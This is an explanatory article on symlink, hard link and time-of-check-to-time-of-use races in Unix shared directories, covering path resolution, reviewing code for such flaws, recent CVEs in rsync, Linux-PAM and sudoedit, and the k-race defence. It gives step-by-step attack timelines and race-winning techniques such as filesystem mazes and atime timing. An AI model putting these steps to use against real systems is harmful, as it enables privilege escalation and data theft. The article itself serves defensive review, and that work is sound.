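# Symlink, hard link and check-then-use races in shared directories

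## How a file name can lead to a different file the second time it is used

On Linux and other Unix-like systems, a program usually refers to a file by name, and the kernel (the core of the operating system) looks up that name each time the program uses it. If someone else renames, deletes or replaces the file between two uses, the second use can reach a different file. This becomes a security flaw when a program works in a directory that someone with fewer privileges can also change. That person can place a link there, or swap one file for another, to make the program read, overwrite or delete a file when they lack permission to do so themselves.

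The trusted process is the program whose operations an attacker tries to redirect. It often runs as root, the administrator account for which the kernel waives most permission checks. The less trusted party may be another user of the machine, a container, a script from a downloaded repository or an AI agent. A shared directory is one where the trusted process works and the less trusted party can create, rename or remove entries.

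Such flaws occur in ordinary software. *Portably Solving File TOCTTOU Races with Hardness Amplification*, by Tsafrir, Hertz and colleagues, counted 450 reports of "symlink attack" vulnerabilities in the National Vulnerability Database by September 2007, including some in gzip, Firefox, OpenSSL and Samba. It also cites Wei and Pu's review of security advisories from 2000 to 2004, which found 20 about file races. In 11 of those, the attacker could gain root access.

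### Files, names and links

A Unix file system stores a file separately from its names. The file itself is an inode, a record that, according to Debian's *inode(7)*, holds the owner, group, permission bits, size, several timestamps and a count of the file's hard links. The names are stored in directories, which are in effect tables pairing names with inode numbers. One inode can have several names, and deleting a file by name removes one entry from a table. The inode remains as long as another name or an open handle refers to it.

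A hard link is an additional directory entry for an existing inode. According to the Linux manual's *symlink(7)*, a hard link is indistinguishable from the original because both refer to the same inode number. Hard links cannot refer to directories, and they cannot cross file systems because inode numbers are unique only within a file system.

A symbolic link, or symlink, is a small file whose content is a path. When the kernel reaches one during a lookup, it normally follows that path. A symlink can therefore lead to a directory or another file system, and it can contain a path where nothing exists.

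Making a symlink requires no rights over its target. Anyone who can create files in a directory can create a symlink there that holds the path /etc/shadow, where Linux keeps its password hashes and which only root can read. An ordinary user who tries to read through that link gets an error, because the kernel checks permissions on the target, but a process running as root gets the hashes. A program that looks for symlinks will not notice a hard link, because a hard link to a regular file is itself a regular file, and the only trace is a link count above one. Older Unix systems let users make hard links to files they did not own, which Linux can now restrict.

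Whether someone may delete or rename a file depends mainly on their permissions over the directory, because the operation changes the directory's table. Without the sticky bit, any user could delete other users' files in a directory that everyone can write to, such as /tmp. The sticky bit prevents this by letting only the file's owner, the directory's owner or a privileged process rename or delete a file. Users can still create new entries under any unused name and replace their own entries as often as they like.

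### How the kernel resolves a path

Path resolution is the kernel's walk from a path to an inode, one component at a time. Suppose a process running as root opens /tmp/job/report. Following the procedure in the Linux manual's *path_resolution(7)*, the kernel does this:

1. The path begins with a slash, so the walk starts at the process's root directory. A path without a leading slash would start at the process's current directory.
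2. The kernel checks that the process may search the root directory, looks up "tmp" there, finds a directory and moves into it.
3. It looks up "job" in /tmp. If "job" is a directory, the kernel moves into it. If "job" is a symlink, the kernel first resolves the path inside the link and carries on from whatever directory that leads to.
4. It looks up the final component, "report", in the directory it has now reached. That entry need not exist, since the process may be about to create it.

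System calls, the requests programs make to the kernel, differ in how they treat a symlink in the final component of a path. By default, open() follows it, while lstat() reports on the link itself and unlink(), which deletes a name, removes the link and leaves the target alone. Nearly every system call follows symlinks in the ancestors, the directories passed through on the way to the final component. The exception on Linux is openat2(), whose flags can forbid this. A program that never follows a link at "report" can therefore still end up in another part of the system because of a link at "job".

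As the kernel walks the path, it checks the calling process's identity against the permission bits of each directory and then of the file. It normally skips this check for root. It doesn't check who created a link along the way unless an administrator has switched on the kernel's link protections.

The kernel looks up a path name again each time a program uses it, so the same name can lead to a different file. If a program calls lstat() and then open() on /tmp/job/report, the kernel follows the path twice and may arrive at two different inodes. *Checking for Race Conditions in File Accesses* (Bishop and Dilger, 1996) compares a path name to a chain of pointers, in which each directory holds the location of the next object. Anyone who can alter one of those pointers can change where the path ends.

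A file descriptor works differently from a file name. It is the small number that open() returns, and the process passes it to later calls such as read() and write(). In Bishop and Dilger's comparison, it is a direct pointer to the object. According to the Linux manual's *open(2)*, the descriptor still refers to the same file if someone later removes the path or makes it refer to another file. A descriptor for a directory likewise remains a stable reference to it after a rename.

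The guarantee covers only which object the descriptor refers to. If the less trusted party can write to the inode, they can still change its contents while the trusted process has it open. And if open() opened the wrong file, the descriptor keeps referring to that file.

### Setuid programs and the confused deputy

The classic trusted process on Unix is a setuid program, which runs with the permissions of the executable file's owner, no matter who starts it. The process has a real user ID, that of the person who started it, and an effective user ID, that of the file's owner. The kernel ordinarily uses the effective user ID to decide whether the process may open a file.

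*Fixing Races for Fun and Profit*, by Borisov, Johnson and colleagues, illustrates the problem using a printing program. Ordinary users cannot write to the printer queue, so the administrator makes the program setuid root, which lets it add their files to the queue. The program should print only files that the user is allowed to read. But as root it can open any file on the system, so a successful open() doesn't show that the user has permission to read the file. If the program makes no other check, a user can print /etc/shadow and get the password hashes.

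Such a program is a confused deputy, which holds authority for one purpose and is led by someone else to use it for theirs. The term comes from Hardy's *The Confused Deputy*, which tells a "nearly true story" about a compiler at the timesharing company Tymshare. The compiler had permission to write in its own home directory, where it kept usage statistics. Customers could also name a file to receive debugging output. One customer gave the name of the company's billing file, which was in the same directory, and the compiler overwrote the billing records. Hardy attributed this to the compiler having two sources of authority, its invoker and its own licence, and no way to specify which one it was using for a given write.

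That case involved only a bare file name, with no link or race, because a name identifies a file without granting any authority to use it. Hardy's remedy was the capability, a token that both identifies a file and grants authority to use it, so the customer would have handed over the right to write to the file along with its identity. Passing an open file descriptor from one process to another has much the same effect.

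The Unix access() call lets a setuid program check whether its invoker could read or write a given file, and open the file only if so. Borisov and colleagues point out that this check is flawed because its result describes the file system at some moment in the past.

### The race between access() and open()

In the timeline below, a user called Ann starts a setuid-root program that saves data in a file she chooses. The timeline follows an example in Bishop and Dilger, who found the flaw in several versions of xterm, a terminal program that could log sessions to a file.

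| Step | Trusted process (runs as root, started by Ann) | Less trusted party (Ann) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | | Creates an ordinary file, /tmp/X, and gives the program that name. |
| 2 | Calls access() on /tmp/X. The kernel applies the real user ID, Ann's. Ann may write to her own file, so the check succeeds. | |
| 3 | | Deletes /tmp/X and creates a link of the same name that leads to /etc/passwd, the list of user accounts. |
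| 4 | Calls open() on /tmp/X for writing. The kernel applies the effective user ID, root's. It resolves the name again, reaches /etc/passwd and opens it. | |
| 5 | Writes Ann's data through the descriptor, into /etc/passwd. | |

The kernel tested Ann's rights over one file and then used root's rights on another, /etc/passwd, without testing Ann's rights over it. The sticky bit on /tmp does not prevent this, because Ann owns the file she deletes in step 3.

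Bishop and Dilger describe an attacker who puts a hard link in the final component of the path, while Borisov and colleagues describe one who changes a symlink earlier in the path. The second attacker prepares two directories, each containing a link with the same name. One link leads to a public file and the other to /etc/shadow. The path given to the program passes through a symlink to the first directory. After access() succeeds, the attacker points that symlink at the second directory, so open() follows the same path to the password hashes in /etc/shadow.

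The Linux manual page for *access(2)* warns that using the call to check a file before opening it creates a security hole, and that programmers should avoid it. The FreeBSD manual, which Tsafrir and colleagues quote, says the call "should never be used". Checking a second time leaves another gap before the file is opened, and an attacker who can swap the file once can usually do it again.

This flaw is called a time-of-check-to-time-of-use race, or TOCTOU race (many papers write TOCTTOU). The race window is the time between the check and the moment the use resolves the name. The idea is older than the Unix examples. In a passage that Tsafrir and colleagues quote, *Operating System Integrity in OS/VS2* (McPhee, 1974), which is about an IBM mainframe system, describes an interval between a validity check and the operation that depends on it, in which "the validity-check variables can deliberately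 be changed", so that the system performs an invalid operation. Two research projects of the 1970s, Research Into Secure Operating Systems and Program Analysis, classed such flaws among errors of timing or synchronization.

McPhee's description fits any data that a program checks and then relies on. Bishop and Dilger narrowed it to the case that matters for files, which they call a binding flaw, where a program wrongly relies on a name remaining bound to the same object. In their account, the first call need not be a permission check. One pattern their analysis tool reported was creating a temporary file and then changing its owner, using the name both times. Creating the file binds the name to it, and the change of owner relies on that binding still being in place.

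The flaw requires two conditions. The programming condition concerns the code, and is met when a call depends on what an earlier call established and there is an interval between the two. The environmental condition concerns the machine, and is met when someone untrusted can change which file the name refers to during that interval. Code that meets the first condition is harmless in a directory that only root can alter, but becomes exploitable when an administrator points it at /tmp.

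For the environmental condition they give a formula. Let w(I, o) be true if some untrusted user can change the binding of o during the interval I. For a path through directories d₁ to dₙ to a file f,

w(I, d₁/d₂/…/dₙ/f) = w(I, d₁) ∨ w(I, d₂) ∨ … ∨ w(I, dₙ) ∨ w(I, f)

where ∨ means "or". One changeable component anywhere makes the whole path untrustworthy. A symlink on the path brings in every component of the path it holds, so these need examining too.

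### Planted links and races

Many symlink attacks involve no race. Suppose a nightly job running as root always writes its log to /tmp/backup.log. During the day, Ann creates a symlink at that path to /etc/passwd. When the job opens its log for writing, the kernel follows the link unless its link protections prevent it. This is a planted link, meaning one that is in place before the trusted process opens the file. Ann only needs to know or guess the file name, and she doesn't have to do anything while the job is running.

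A program can try to guard against planted links by checking a file before opening it, but an attacker may be able to replace the file between the two steps. The mail program binmail, another of Bishop and Dilger's cases, delivered letters as root by appending them to the recipient's mailbox. It first called lstat() to make sure that the mailbox was a regular file rather than a symlink. This check would have caught a symlink planted beforehand, but an attacker could wait for lstat() to finish, delete the mailbox and put a link to the password file in its place. Binmail would then append the letter to the password file, and suitable contents in the letter would let the attacker log in as root without a password. The attacker could also avoid the need for timing by planting a hard link in advance, which would have passed the check as a regular file.

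So the two attacks need different fixes. The trusted process has to detect or refuse a planted link that is already there. To prevent a race, it has to make sure it uses the same object it checked, which it cannot do by checking the object more thoroughly by name.

Both depend on the same three conditions. The trusted process must have authority that the other party lacks, or the other party gains nothing. The other party must be able to change at least one component of the path. And the trusted process must look the file up by name when it acts on it, since once it holds a descriptor for the right object, changes to the name no longer affect which object it uses.

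### What a redirected operation yields

The attacker's gain depends on what the trusted process was about to do. If it was about to read a file, it may disclose the contents of a protected one instead, as when the printing program prints /etc/shadow. The attacker still needs to see the output, but programs usually read a user's file to show it, copy it or send it somewhere.

A redirected write damages or alters a file. Hardy's compiler destroyed the billing records with debugging output. If the attacker also controls what the program writes, as with binmail, the attacker can gain control of the machine. A redirected write can also create a file in a directory where the attacker can't. On SunOS and HP-UX, the passwd program let users choose which password file it worked on, and it looked up that file's directory by name several times in one run. Bishop and Dilger describe an attacker who supplies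 a path through a symlink and switches the link three times during the run. The program reads a forged file from the attacker's directory and leaves a copy in the victim's home directory as .rhosts, which lists the accounts that may log in without a password.

An attacker can redirect a deletion even though unlink() never follows a symlink in the final component of a path. Many sites run a script as root that clears old files out of /tmp. In an example that Tsafrir and colleagues take from Mazières and Kaashoek, the attacker creates a directory /tmp/etc containing a file called passwd. The script confirms that /tmp/etc is a real directory and lists its contents. The attacker then renames the directory and puts a symlink to /etc in its place. When the script deletes /tmp/etc/passwd, the kernel follows the symlink in the middle of the path and deletes the system's /etc/passwd.

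Changes to a file's ownership or permissions are easy to overlook because the program doesn't read or write the file's contents. The ordinary chown command, which changes a file's owner, follows a symlink given as its argument and changes the owner of the target. If a root process gives Ann ownership of a file by name and the name leads to /etc/shadow, she becomes the owner of the file that holds the password hashes. An owner can set a file's permission bits, so she can then read and rewrite the file at any time.

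## Finding the operations that can be redirected

A large program may perform thousands of file operations, and an attacker can redirect only some of them. To find those, a reviewer can use Bishop and Dilger's two conditions: someone untrusted can change where a path leads, and the program relies on that not changing. Starting with the directories saves work, because code whose paths only root can change needs no further attention.

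### Who can change the path

For each path the program uses, the reviewer lists the directories along it and who can write to each one. Bishop and Dilger's test for a single component requires that a trusted user own it and that neither the general public nor a group with an untrusted member have write permission. They make an exception for sticky directories such as /tmp, which a path may pass through if the next component already exists and a trusted user owns it, since other users cannot remove that component.

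The test for the final component of a path depends on how the program uses the file. If the program will overwrite it, the old contents don't matter, and the reviewer can concentrate on the directories. If the program will read it, anyone who can write to the file can supply false data without changing any name.

Some of the people and programs that can write to a directory are easy to overlook. Wei and Pu (2005), in *TOCTTOU Vulnerabilities in UNIX-Style File Systems*, treated 29 directories as safe because root owns them, including /var/lib and /var/run. But such directories often contain subdirectories owned by the accounts that services run under. If root later works in one of these subdirectories, the service account is the less trusted party. Naeem and Henry (2026), in *Taking Time Out of TOCTOU*, reproduced 17 known flaws by pausing a program at a chosen system call. The attackers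 in their cases include a mail server's service account, the owner of a directory into which root installs software, and a container that shares a volume with another container.

### Which calls use a name

The reviewer then marks every operation that takes a path. Opening a file is the obvious one, but Wei and Pu list 16 Linux calls that can act on the wrong object, including those that create directories, change owners, set timestamps, run programs and mount file systems. The reviewer also marks library functions such as fopen(), which make these system calls internally, and every shell script command that takes a file name. Calls such as unlinkat() also count, because they accept a directory descriptor but still look up the rest of the path by name.

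Next, the reviewer pairs each of these calls with the earlier call it depends on. The table follows Bishop and Dilger's rules for deciding whether another process can change the object between the two calls.

| Earlier call | Later call | Can the object change in between? |
|---|---|---|
| Uses a name | Uses the same name | Yes. The kernel resolves the name twice. |
| Checks a name without opening it | Uses a descriptor from a separate lookup | Yes. The descriptor may refer to a different object. |
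| Uses a descriptor | Uses the name that the descriptor came from | Yes. The name may have moved on. |
| Opens a name and gets a descriptor | Uses that descriptor | No. |
| Uses a descriptor | Uses the same descriptor | No. |

Wei and Pu count 224 pairs of calls that could form a race. Going by the sizes of their sets, only 44 begin with an explicit check, stat() or access(). In the other 180, the earlier call creates, removes or changes something, and the later one depends on that result still being in place. Searching the source code only for access() and stat() would miss about four-fifths of the pairs.

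A program that writes to a fixed name in /tmp without checking it first is vulnerable to a planted link, even though there is no race between a check and a use. The reviewer should therefore also examine any call that uses a name in a shared directory without an earlier check.

Finally, the reviewer asks what the attacker would gain, which can depend on a single argument. In Wei and Pu's example, a root process that sets a file's mode to 0666 could make /etc/passwd writable by everyone, and one that sets it to 0644 could make /etc/shadow readable. They dismiss a mode of 0600 because it gives the attacker no access to a file owned by someone else, but it could still lock other users out of a file they need.

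### Recurring patterns

A predictable temporary name is the simplest pattern. The Enlightened Sound Daemon created a directory called /tmp/.esd and then gave every user full permissions on it. In the attack that Wei and Pu describe, someone first creates a symlink at /tmp/.esd pointing to the victim's home directory. The daemon's mkdir() call fails because the name is taken. If the daemon ignores the error, its chmod() call follows the link and gives every user full permissions on the home directory.

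A random file name makes it difficult to plant a link in advance, but once the file exists, anyone who can list the directory can see the name. The package manager rpm wrote a temporary script to a file in /var/tmp with a random suffix, then started a shell to run it. Wei and Pu's attack program found the name by listing the directory. Every user could write to the script, so the attack program could add a command for root's shell to run without needing a link.

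In another common pattern, the mailbox race from binmail, a program calls lstat() or stat() on a name and then opens the same name. Wei and Pu classify 22 programs with known races, and 12 of them, including CUPS, Samba and OpenOffice, called stat() and then open(). A reader may take the check as evidence that the program is safe.

The script that cleans /tmp is harder to spot. Tsafrir and colleagues give this order of events:

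| Step | Trusted process (cleaning script, runs as root) | Less trusted party |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | | Creates the directory /tmp/etc. |
| 2 | | Creates a file called passwd inside it. |
| 3 | Lists /tmp and finds "etc". | |
| 4 | Calls lstat() on /tmp/etc, which is a real directory. | |
| 5 | Lists /tmp/etc and finds "passwd". | |
| 6 | | Renames /tmp/etc to /tmp/x. |
| 7 | | Creates a symlink at /tmp/etc that leads to /etc. |
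| 8 | Calls unlink() on /tmp/etc/passwd. The kernel follows the link and deletes /etc/passwd. | |

The sticky bit does not prevent step 6 because the attacker owns the directory. The check in step 4 and the deletion in step 8 use different paths, so a reviewer who looks only for identical paths will not connect them. The reviewer has to pair a check on a directory with every later operation whose path passes through that directory.

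The same kind of flaw affected userdel, the command that removes a user account. An option makes userdel also delete the user's home directory, which it does as root in a directory tree that the user controls. An attacker could redirect the deletion to files outside the home directory (CVE-2013-4235). Naeem and Henry reproduced the flaw in version 4.12.1 of shadow, the package that contains userdel.

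Recursive changes of owner or mode carry the same risk, because the program handles many names in one run. Suppose a root script makes the account "app" the owner of everything under /srv/app, using a full path for each file. The script lists /srv/app/data and finds a file called passwd. If the app account replaces "data" with a symlink to /etc before the script changes that file's owner, the script makes app the owner of /etc/passwd instead.

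Redirecting a single chown() call can give an attacker ownership of a system file. When root used the editor vi to save a user's file, vi renamed the original as a backup and created a new file under the old name. Root owned the new file, so vi then called chown() to give it back to the user. In the race that Wei and Pu found, the user replaces the new file with a link to /etc/passwd before the chown() call, and becomes the owner of /etc/passwd. Calls to chmod() can be redirected in the same way. Naeem and Henry redirected one in rpm 4.18.0 during a package upgrade, which made a file that only root could read and write readable and writable by everyone.

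A hard link can produce the same result without a race. In the /srv/app example, the app account could create a hard link to /etc/shadow in the tree before the script starts, if the file system and the kernel allow it. The script would then change the owner of /etc/shadow, even if it refused every symlink.

An attacker can also plant an ordinary file or a FIFO instead of a link. Suppose a root program writes a confidential report to /tmp/report, and Ann has already created an ordinary file there. If the program's open() call accepts an existing file, the report goes into a file that Ann owns and can read. She could also plant a FIFO, a special file that passes data from one process to another. The open() call would normally wait until another process opened the FIFO for reading, so Ann could stall the program or collect its output. Bishop and Dilger found a related race in the mail server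 sendmail, which checked that a file named in its configuration was a regular file before reading it. An attacker could replace the file with a terminal after the check.

### Names that collide when files are copied

Copying or unpacking files can create a redirection even when nobody else can write to the destination. Most Linux file systems treat "Foo" and "foo" as different names, while Windows file systems usually treat them as the same. If a program copies both from a case-sensitive directory to a case-insensitive one, the names collide. *Unsafe at Any Copy* (Basu, Sampson and colleagues, 2022) studied how six Linux copying utilities respond to such collisions. Many of the responses silently overwrote data or changed permissions.

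A flaw in the version-control program Git, CVE-2021-21300, shows how a collision can become an attack. As Basu and colleagues explain it, the attacker publishes a repository with a directory called "A" and a symlink called "a". The link leads to .git/hooks, where Git keeps scripts that it runs automatically. The directory contains a script called post-checkout, and the attacker marks it so that Git will write it late. When a victim clones the repository onto a case-insensitive file system:

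1. Git creates the directory "A", then replaces it with the symlink "a", because the file system treats the two names as one.
2. Git writes A/post-checkout. The path now goes through the symlink, so the script ends up in .git/hooks.
3. Git finishes the download and runs the script.

An attacker may not need access to the victim's machine, because programs that unpack archives, clone repositories or restore backups use file names taken from the source. A reviewer of such a program must therefore treat whoever chose those names as untrusted.

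Checking for names that differ only in case is not enough, because file systems have different rules for which characters match. Basu and colleagues give the example of the Kelvin sign, a separate Unicode character that looks like the letter K. The Windows file system NTFS and Apple's APFS treat it as equal to "k", but ZFS does not, even when it ignores case. Two files whose names differ only in this character can therefore coexist on ZFS and collide when someone copies them to NTFS. The rules can also vary within one Linux file system, because ext4 has let users make individual directories case-insensitive since kernel 5.2, released in 2019.

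### Three recent cases

The file-copying program rsync can run as a daemon that serves directory trees, called modules. By default, the daemon uses chroot() to make the module its root directory, so that paths cannot lead outside it. An administrator can turn this off with "use chroot = no", and then the daemon's own code has to keep each path inside the module. *rsync 3.4.3 released* (Tridgell, 2026) announced fixes for two races in this configuration.

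In CVE-2026-29518, a local user with write access to a module could replace a parent directory with a symlink between rsync's check and its open() call. Rsync could then read or overwrite a file outside the module. The program already had a function for opening such paths safely, written for an earlier flaw, but did not use it in this configuration. Tridgell then audited the rest of the code and found the same race in 11 other calls, including chmod(), rename(), unlink() and mkdir(). These became CVE-2026-43619.

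According to the *CVE-2026-43619* entry in OSV, a database of open-source vulnerabilities, an attacker could use these calls to apply sender-supplied permissions, ownership, timestamps or names to files outside the module. Protecting open() had not protected any of these operations. A reviewer who finds one unsafe call needs to check every other call that uses the same path.

Linux-PAM is a collection of modules that programs use to log users in. One module, pam_namespace, can give each user a private version of a shared directory such as /tmp. A report on a mailing list archived by Openwall (2025) described a flaw in this module, CVE-2025-6020, that could let a local user gain root access. According to Arch Linux's *CVE-2025-6020 log*, a system is vulnerable if a user controls the path to either the shared directory or the private one.

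During login, the module prepares these directories as root. In Naeem and Henry's reproduction, the attacker swaps part of the path for a symlink just before the module calls mkdir(), and root creates the directory somewhere else. The code is the same on every system, but the conditions for the attack are not met if the administrator keeps both paths under root's control. The maintainers released a fix in version 1.7.1, but it was incomplete, so NixOS lists a further vulnerability, CVE-2025-8941.

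Sudoedit lets a user edit a protected file without running the editor as root. It makes a temporary copy, starts the user's editor on the copy and then writes the changes back. On systems with SELinux, a Linux access-control system, a helper called sesh created the temporary files and sudoedit changed their owner with chown(). Sudo's announcement describes two races, one for each chown() call.

The user could also exploit this without any timing. Sudoedit runs the user's chosen editor after it creates the temporary file and before it changes the file's owner. A user could supply a program that replaced the file with a symlink and then exited, and sudoedit would change the owner of the link's target. A reviewer should look closely at any point where a trusted process waits for something that the less trusted party controls.

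According to Red Hat's *CVE-2021-23240*, the flaw could let an attacker change the owner of an arbitrary file to the account whose rights sudoedit was using. Red Hat rated the impact as low for its own distribution, where SELinux's enforcing mode and the kernel's symlink protection are both on by default and block the attack. To reproduce the flaw, Naeem and Henry had to switch SELinux to permissive mode and turn off the symlink protection.

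### Searching source code

Bishop and Dilger built an early tool for finding these races, a Perl script that searched C source code for two file calls with the same path argument. They ran it on sendmail 8.6.10, and it reported 24 possible races, five of which they judged to be real after reading the code. Many of the false reports involved two calls that could never run one after the other, or a variable that held a different file name each time.

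Sendmail had a race condition that could expose the system's passwords. When it delivered a message by appending it to a file, it recorded the file's permissions with stat() and later restored them with chmod(). Between the two calls, an attacker could replace the file with the protected password file, which then received the original file's more open permissions. In Bishop and Dilger's demonstration, a password file that only root could read became readable by everyone.

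The script also missed real races. It recognized a pair only if both calls used the same text for the path, so it missed pairs that referred to the path by two different variable names. It looked at one function at a time, and only at pairs in which both calls used path names. Better analysis can find more of these races, but Bishop and Dilger show that no analyzer can correctly decide for every program whether it has an exploitable race.

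Tsafrir and colleagues describe three later tools, ITS4, Eau Claire and MOPS, as more general, accurate and scalable than this approach. MOPS uses model checking, which systematically explores the sequences of operations a program might perform. Source analysis can cover code that rarely runs, but it usually cannot determine which directory a path will lead to on a particular machine, or who can write there. Someone has to check those conditions for each problem the analysis reports.

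### Watching programs run

Wei and Pu modified the Linux kernel to record file calls as programs ran. Their software grouped the calls by path, looked for any of the 224 pairs and tested whether an attacker could benefit. They tried about 130 common utilities on Red Hat Linux 9 and found five possible flaws:

| Program | Pair of calls | Possible result |
|---|---|---|
| vi | open(), then chown() | The attacker becomes the owner of /etc/passwd. |
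| rpm | open(), then open() again | Root runs the attacker's command. |
| emacs | open(), then chmod() | The attacker can read /etc/shadow. |
| gedit | rename(), then chown() | The attacker becomes the owner of /etc/passwd. |
| esd | mkdir(), then chmod() | The attacker gets full access to another user's home directory. |

They confirmed the flaws in vi, rpm and emacs with working attacks. Their attacks on gedit rarely succeeded, and they postponed testing esd because someone had already reported that flaw. None of the five pairs begins with stat() or access(), so a search for explicit checks would have missed them all. Because they recorded calls from the whole system, they also found the race in rpm, where one process wrote the script and another ran it.

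This method examines only what a program does during the test, so Wei and Pu warn that it can miss flaws in code their tests never reached. Their model also leaves out planted links in programs that never check the name first. Their list of calls includes unlink() and rmdir() only as the first of a pair, so the method would not report the /tmp cleaner or the redirected deletions in userdel and rsync.

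False reports were also a problem. In one test of 33 programs, 75% of the reports were false, and Wei and Pu reduced this to 27% by improving their filters and test conditions. Some false reports came from unrelated processes that happened to use the same file. Others were real races with no obvious benefit to an attacker. One option in rpm could open /etc/shadow, for example, but rpm could not process the file because it was in the wrong format.

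STING, which Vijayakumar, Schiffman and Jaeger presented in 2012, attacks programs while they run. As Naeem and Henry describe it, STING uses a modified kernel to interfere with name lookups across the whole system, then records each attacked call as vulnerable or defended. A successful attack is much stronger evidence of a vulnerability than a suspicious pair of calls, but a defended call shows only that one particular attack failed. STING also cannot test a lookup that no program makes during the run.

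The methods work best together because a source search can cover rarely used code, and runtime tests can show which paths and permissions matter on a real system. Both still require reading the code around each result. Tridgell found the 11 additional unsafe calls in rsync by auditing the program after others reported the race in open().

### How common these flaws are

These flaws were a regular problem in the early 2000s. Of the 450 "symlink attack" entries in the US National Vulnerability Database by September 2007, 73 were from 2001 and 106 from 2005. Wei and Pu's 20 advisories from CERT, a security coordination centre, cover races, so the two counts measure different things. A planted symlink can work without a race, and some races use a hard link or a renamed directory instead.

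Modern databases sort flaws into numbered weakness classes. The most relevant are CWE-59 for following links, CWE-61 for following Unix symlinks and CWE-367 for time-of-check-to-time-of-use races. Adding up the flaws in these classes would give an unreliable total. OSV lists the rsync flaw under both CWE-59 and CWE-367, so the sum would count it twice. The sum would miss the Linux-PAM flaw, because OSV's *CVE-2025-6020* lists it under CWE-22, the class for paths that escape a permitted directory.

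Individual reports show that such flaws still occur in widely used software. Naeem and Henry reproduced 17 flaws by pausing a system call. Six of these have CVE numbers from 2025 or 2026, and they affect rsync, Linux-PAM, Ubuntu's crash reporter Apport and software for running containers. Naeem and Henry chose the cases for testing, so the proportion can't be used to estimate how common such flaws are overall.

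## Judging whether a race can be won

A race window often lasts only a few millionths of a second. Research since 2004 has found that an attacker trying to replace a file in that time can often lengthen the window, try again thousands of times or attack many copies of a program at once. It has also found that extra checks by name don't reliably prevent this.

### Why more checks are not enough

Dean and Hu (2004), in *Fixing Races for Fun and Profit: How to Use access(2)*, asked whether a setuid program could make the access() and open() sequence safe by adding more calls. It might check the file both before and after opening it, for example, and compare inode numbers to see whether anything had changed. They proved that no such sequence is secure under three assumptions:

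1. The program can find out whether the user may access a file only through access() or another method that uses the path name. It cannot find out from a file descriptor.
2. No call that checks permission also returns, in the same step, a descriptor or some other fixed identifier for the file.
3. The attacker can win every race against the program.

The proof treats the program as a list of system calls, each of which is either a permission check or something else. The attacker has a good file, which the user may read, and a bad file, which the user may not. The attacker puts the good file at the path just before each check and replaces it with the bad one just after. Every check then succeeds, and every other call, including every open(), reaches the same bad file, so the program finds no inconsistency however many results it compares. If the program can follow several sequences of calls,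 the attacker can attack each one separately.

Dean and Hu point out that the proof also applies beyond access(), to any case where a program cannot check something and acquire it in a single step and the attacker can win the races.

Each assumption also suggests a way to avoid the problem. The second would no longer hold if open() had an option to apply the real user's permissions, because the kernel would then check the file and return the descriptor in one call. The theorem also doesn't apply to a program that gives up its extra privileges before opening the file. Dean and Hu wanted a method that worked on existing systems without changing the program's identity, so they questioned the third assumption instead.

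### The k-race defence

Dean and Hu first measured how often an attacker could win the ordinary race between access() and open() for a file on a local disk.

| Machine | Attempts | Wins |
|---|---|---|
| Linux, one 500 MHz processor | 1,500,000 | 1 |
| FreeBSD, one 500 MHz processor | 1,000,000 | 14 |
| SunOS, one 40 MHz processor | 1,000,000 | 1,316 |
| Solaris, two 300 MHz processors | 1,000,000 | 117,573 |

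With a single processor, the attacker's program can act only if the kernel switches to it during the race window. The kernel typically lets a process run for tens of milliseconds before switching, and a fast processor can finish both calls well within that time. With two processors, the attacker's program can run at the same time as its target, and in the Solaris test it won almost 12% of the races. Most computers now have several processor cores, so that result is the most relevant of the four.

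Even a very low success rate can be enough for an attacker who can keep trying. The million attempts on FreeBSD took about 13 hours, so the 14 wins came at roughly one an hour.

Dean and Hu's defence, which later papers call the k-race, makes the attacker win many races in a row. The program calls access() and open() as usual, then repeats the pair k times. After each open(), it calls fstat() on the new descriptor and compares the inode and device numbers with those of the first file it opened. With k = 1, the attacker has to arrange the following:

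| Call | File the path must lead to | What happens otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| First access() | Good file | The program refuses the request. |
| First open() | Bad file | The attacker gains nothing. |
| Second access() | Good file | The program refuses the request. |
| Second open() | Bad file | The program sees that the two files differ. |

The attacker must switch files three times, once in each gap between calls. With k repetitions there are 2k + 2 calls and therefore 2k + 1 gaps. If the attacker wins each race with probability p, and the races are independent, the probability of winning them all is about

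p^(2k+1)

If p = 0.1 and k = 7, the attacker has to win 15 races, and the probability of winning them all is 0.1¹⁵, or 10⁻¹⁵. At a million attempts every 20 hours, the first success would take more than two million years on average. Dean and Hu suggested k = 7 based on similar figures.

The defence only suits operations a program can safely repeat. It doesn't work for a call that must create a new file, because the file would already exist on the second attempt. Opening some devices also has side effects, such as rewinding a tape.

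The calculation is also very sensitive to p. With k = 7, an attacker who wins each race with probability 0.9 succeeds 21% of the time, and one who wins each with probability 0.99 succeeds 86% of the time. Dean and Hu knew about this weakness. When they added short sleeps to the program and timed their attack to match, it succeeded nearly every time, even for moderately large k.

They then randomized the length of the sleeps. On Linux, the attack succeeded in 43% of trials with k = 1 and 0.55% with k = 5. They concluded that random delays could stop an attacker from staying synchronized with the program.

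Dean and Hu also conjectured that a single extra round might fully protect a root process on a single-processor machine running Linux 2.4.18. They strongly urged programmers not to rely on this, because the same code could later run on a machine with more processors or a different kernel. Any argument that a window is too short to exploit carries a similar risk.

### Slowing down the trusted process

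Borisov and colleagues replied in 2005 with a paper of the same main title, subtitled *How to Abuse atime*. They showed that an attacker can raise p almost to 1 by choosing a path that takes the kernel a long time to resolve.

They called such a path a filesystem maze. It leads through a very large number of nested directories joined by symlinks. If any of those directories is not in memory, the kernel suspends the program while it reads the directory from disk, and the attacker's program can run during that time. On the Linux version they tested, one path could pass through more than 80,000 directories and require the kernel to read over 300 megabytes.

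The attacker also has to know when each call begins. Unix systems record an access time, or atime, for each symlink and update it when a lookup follows the link. Borisov and colleagues watched the atime of a link near the start of the path. When it changed, the program had begun a lookup, so they redirected an earlier part of the path. The lookup in progress had already passed that point, so the change affected only the next call. Random delays between calls didn't protect the program, because the attacker waited for the next lookup to start.

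They ran 100 trials of each attack:

| System | Wins with k = 7 | Wins with k = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| FreeBSD 4.10 | 92 | 100 |
| Linux 2.6.8 | 98 | 22 |
| Solaris 9 | 100 | 83 |

When k = 7, the attacker has to win 15 races in a row, so 92 successes in 100 trials imply a win rate of about 99.4% per race, if the races are independent. The 22 successes on Linux with k = 100 each required 201 consecutive wins, which still implies a rate above 99% per race. With larger mazes, the attack on Linux succeeded in 83 of 100 trials even with k = 1,000.

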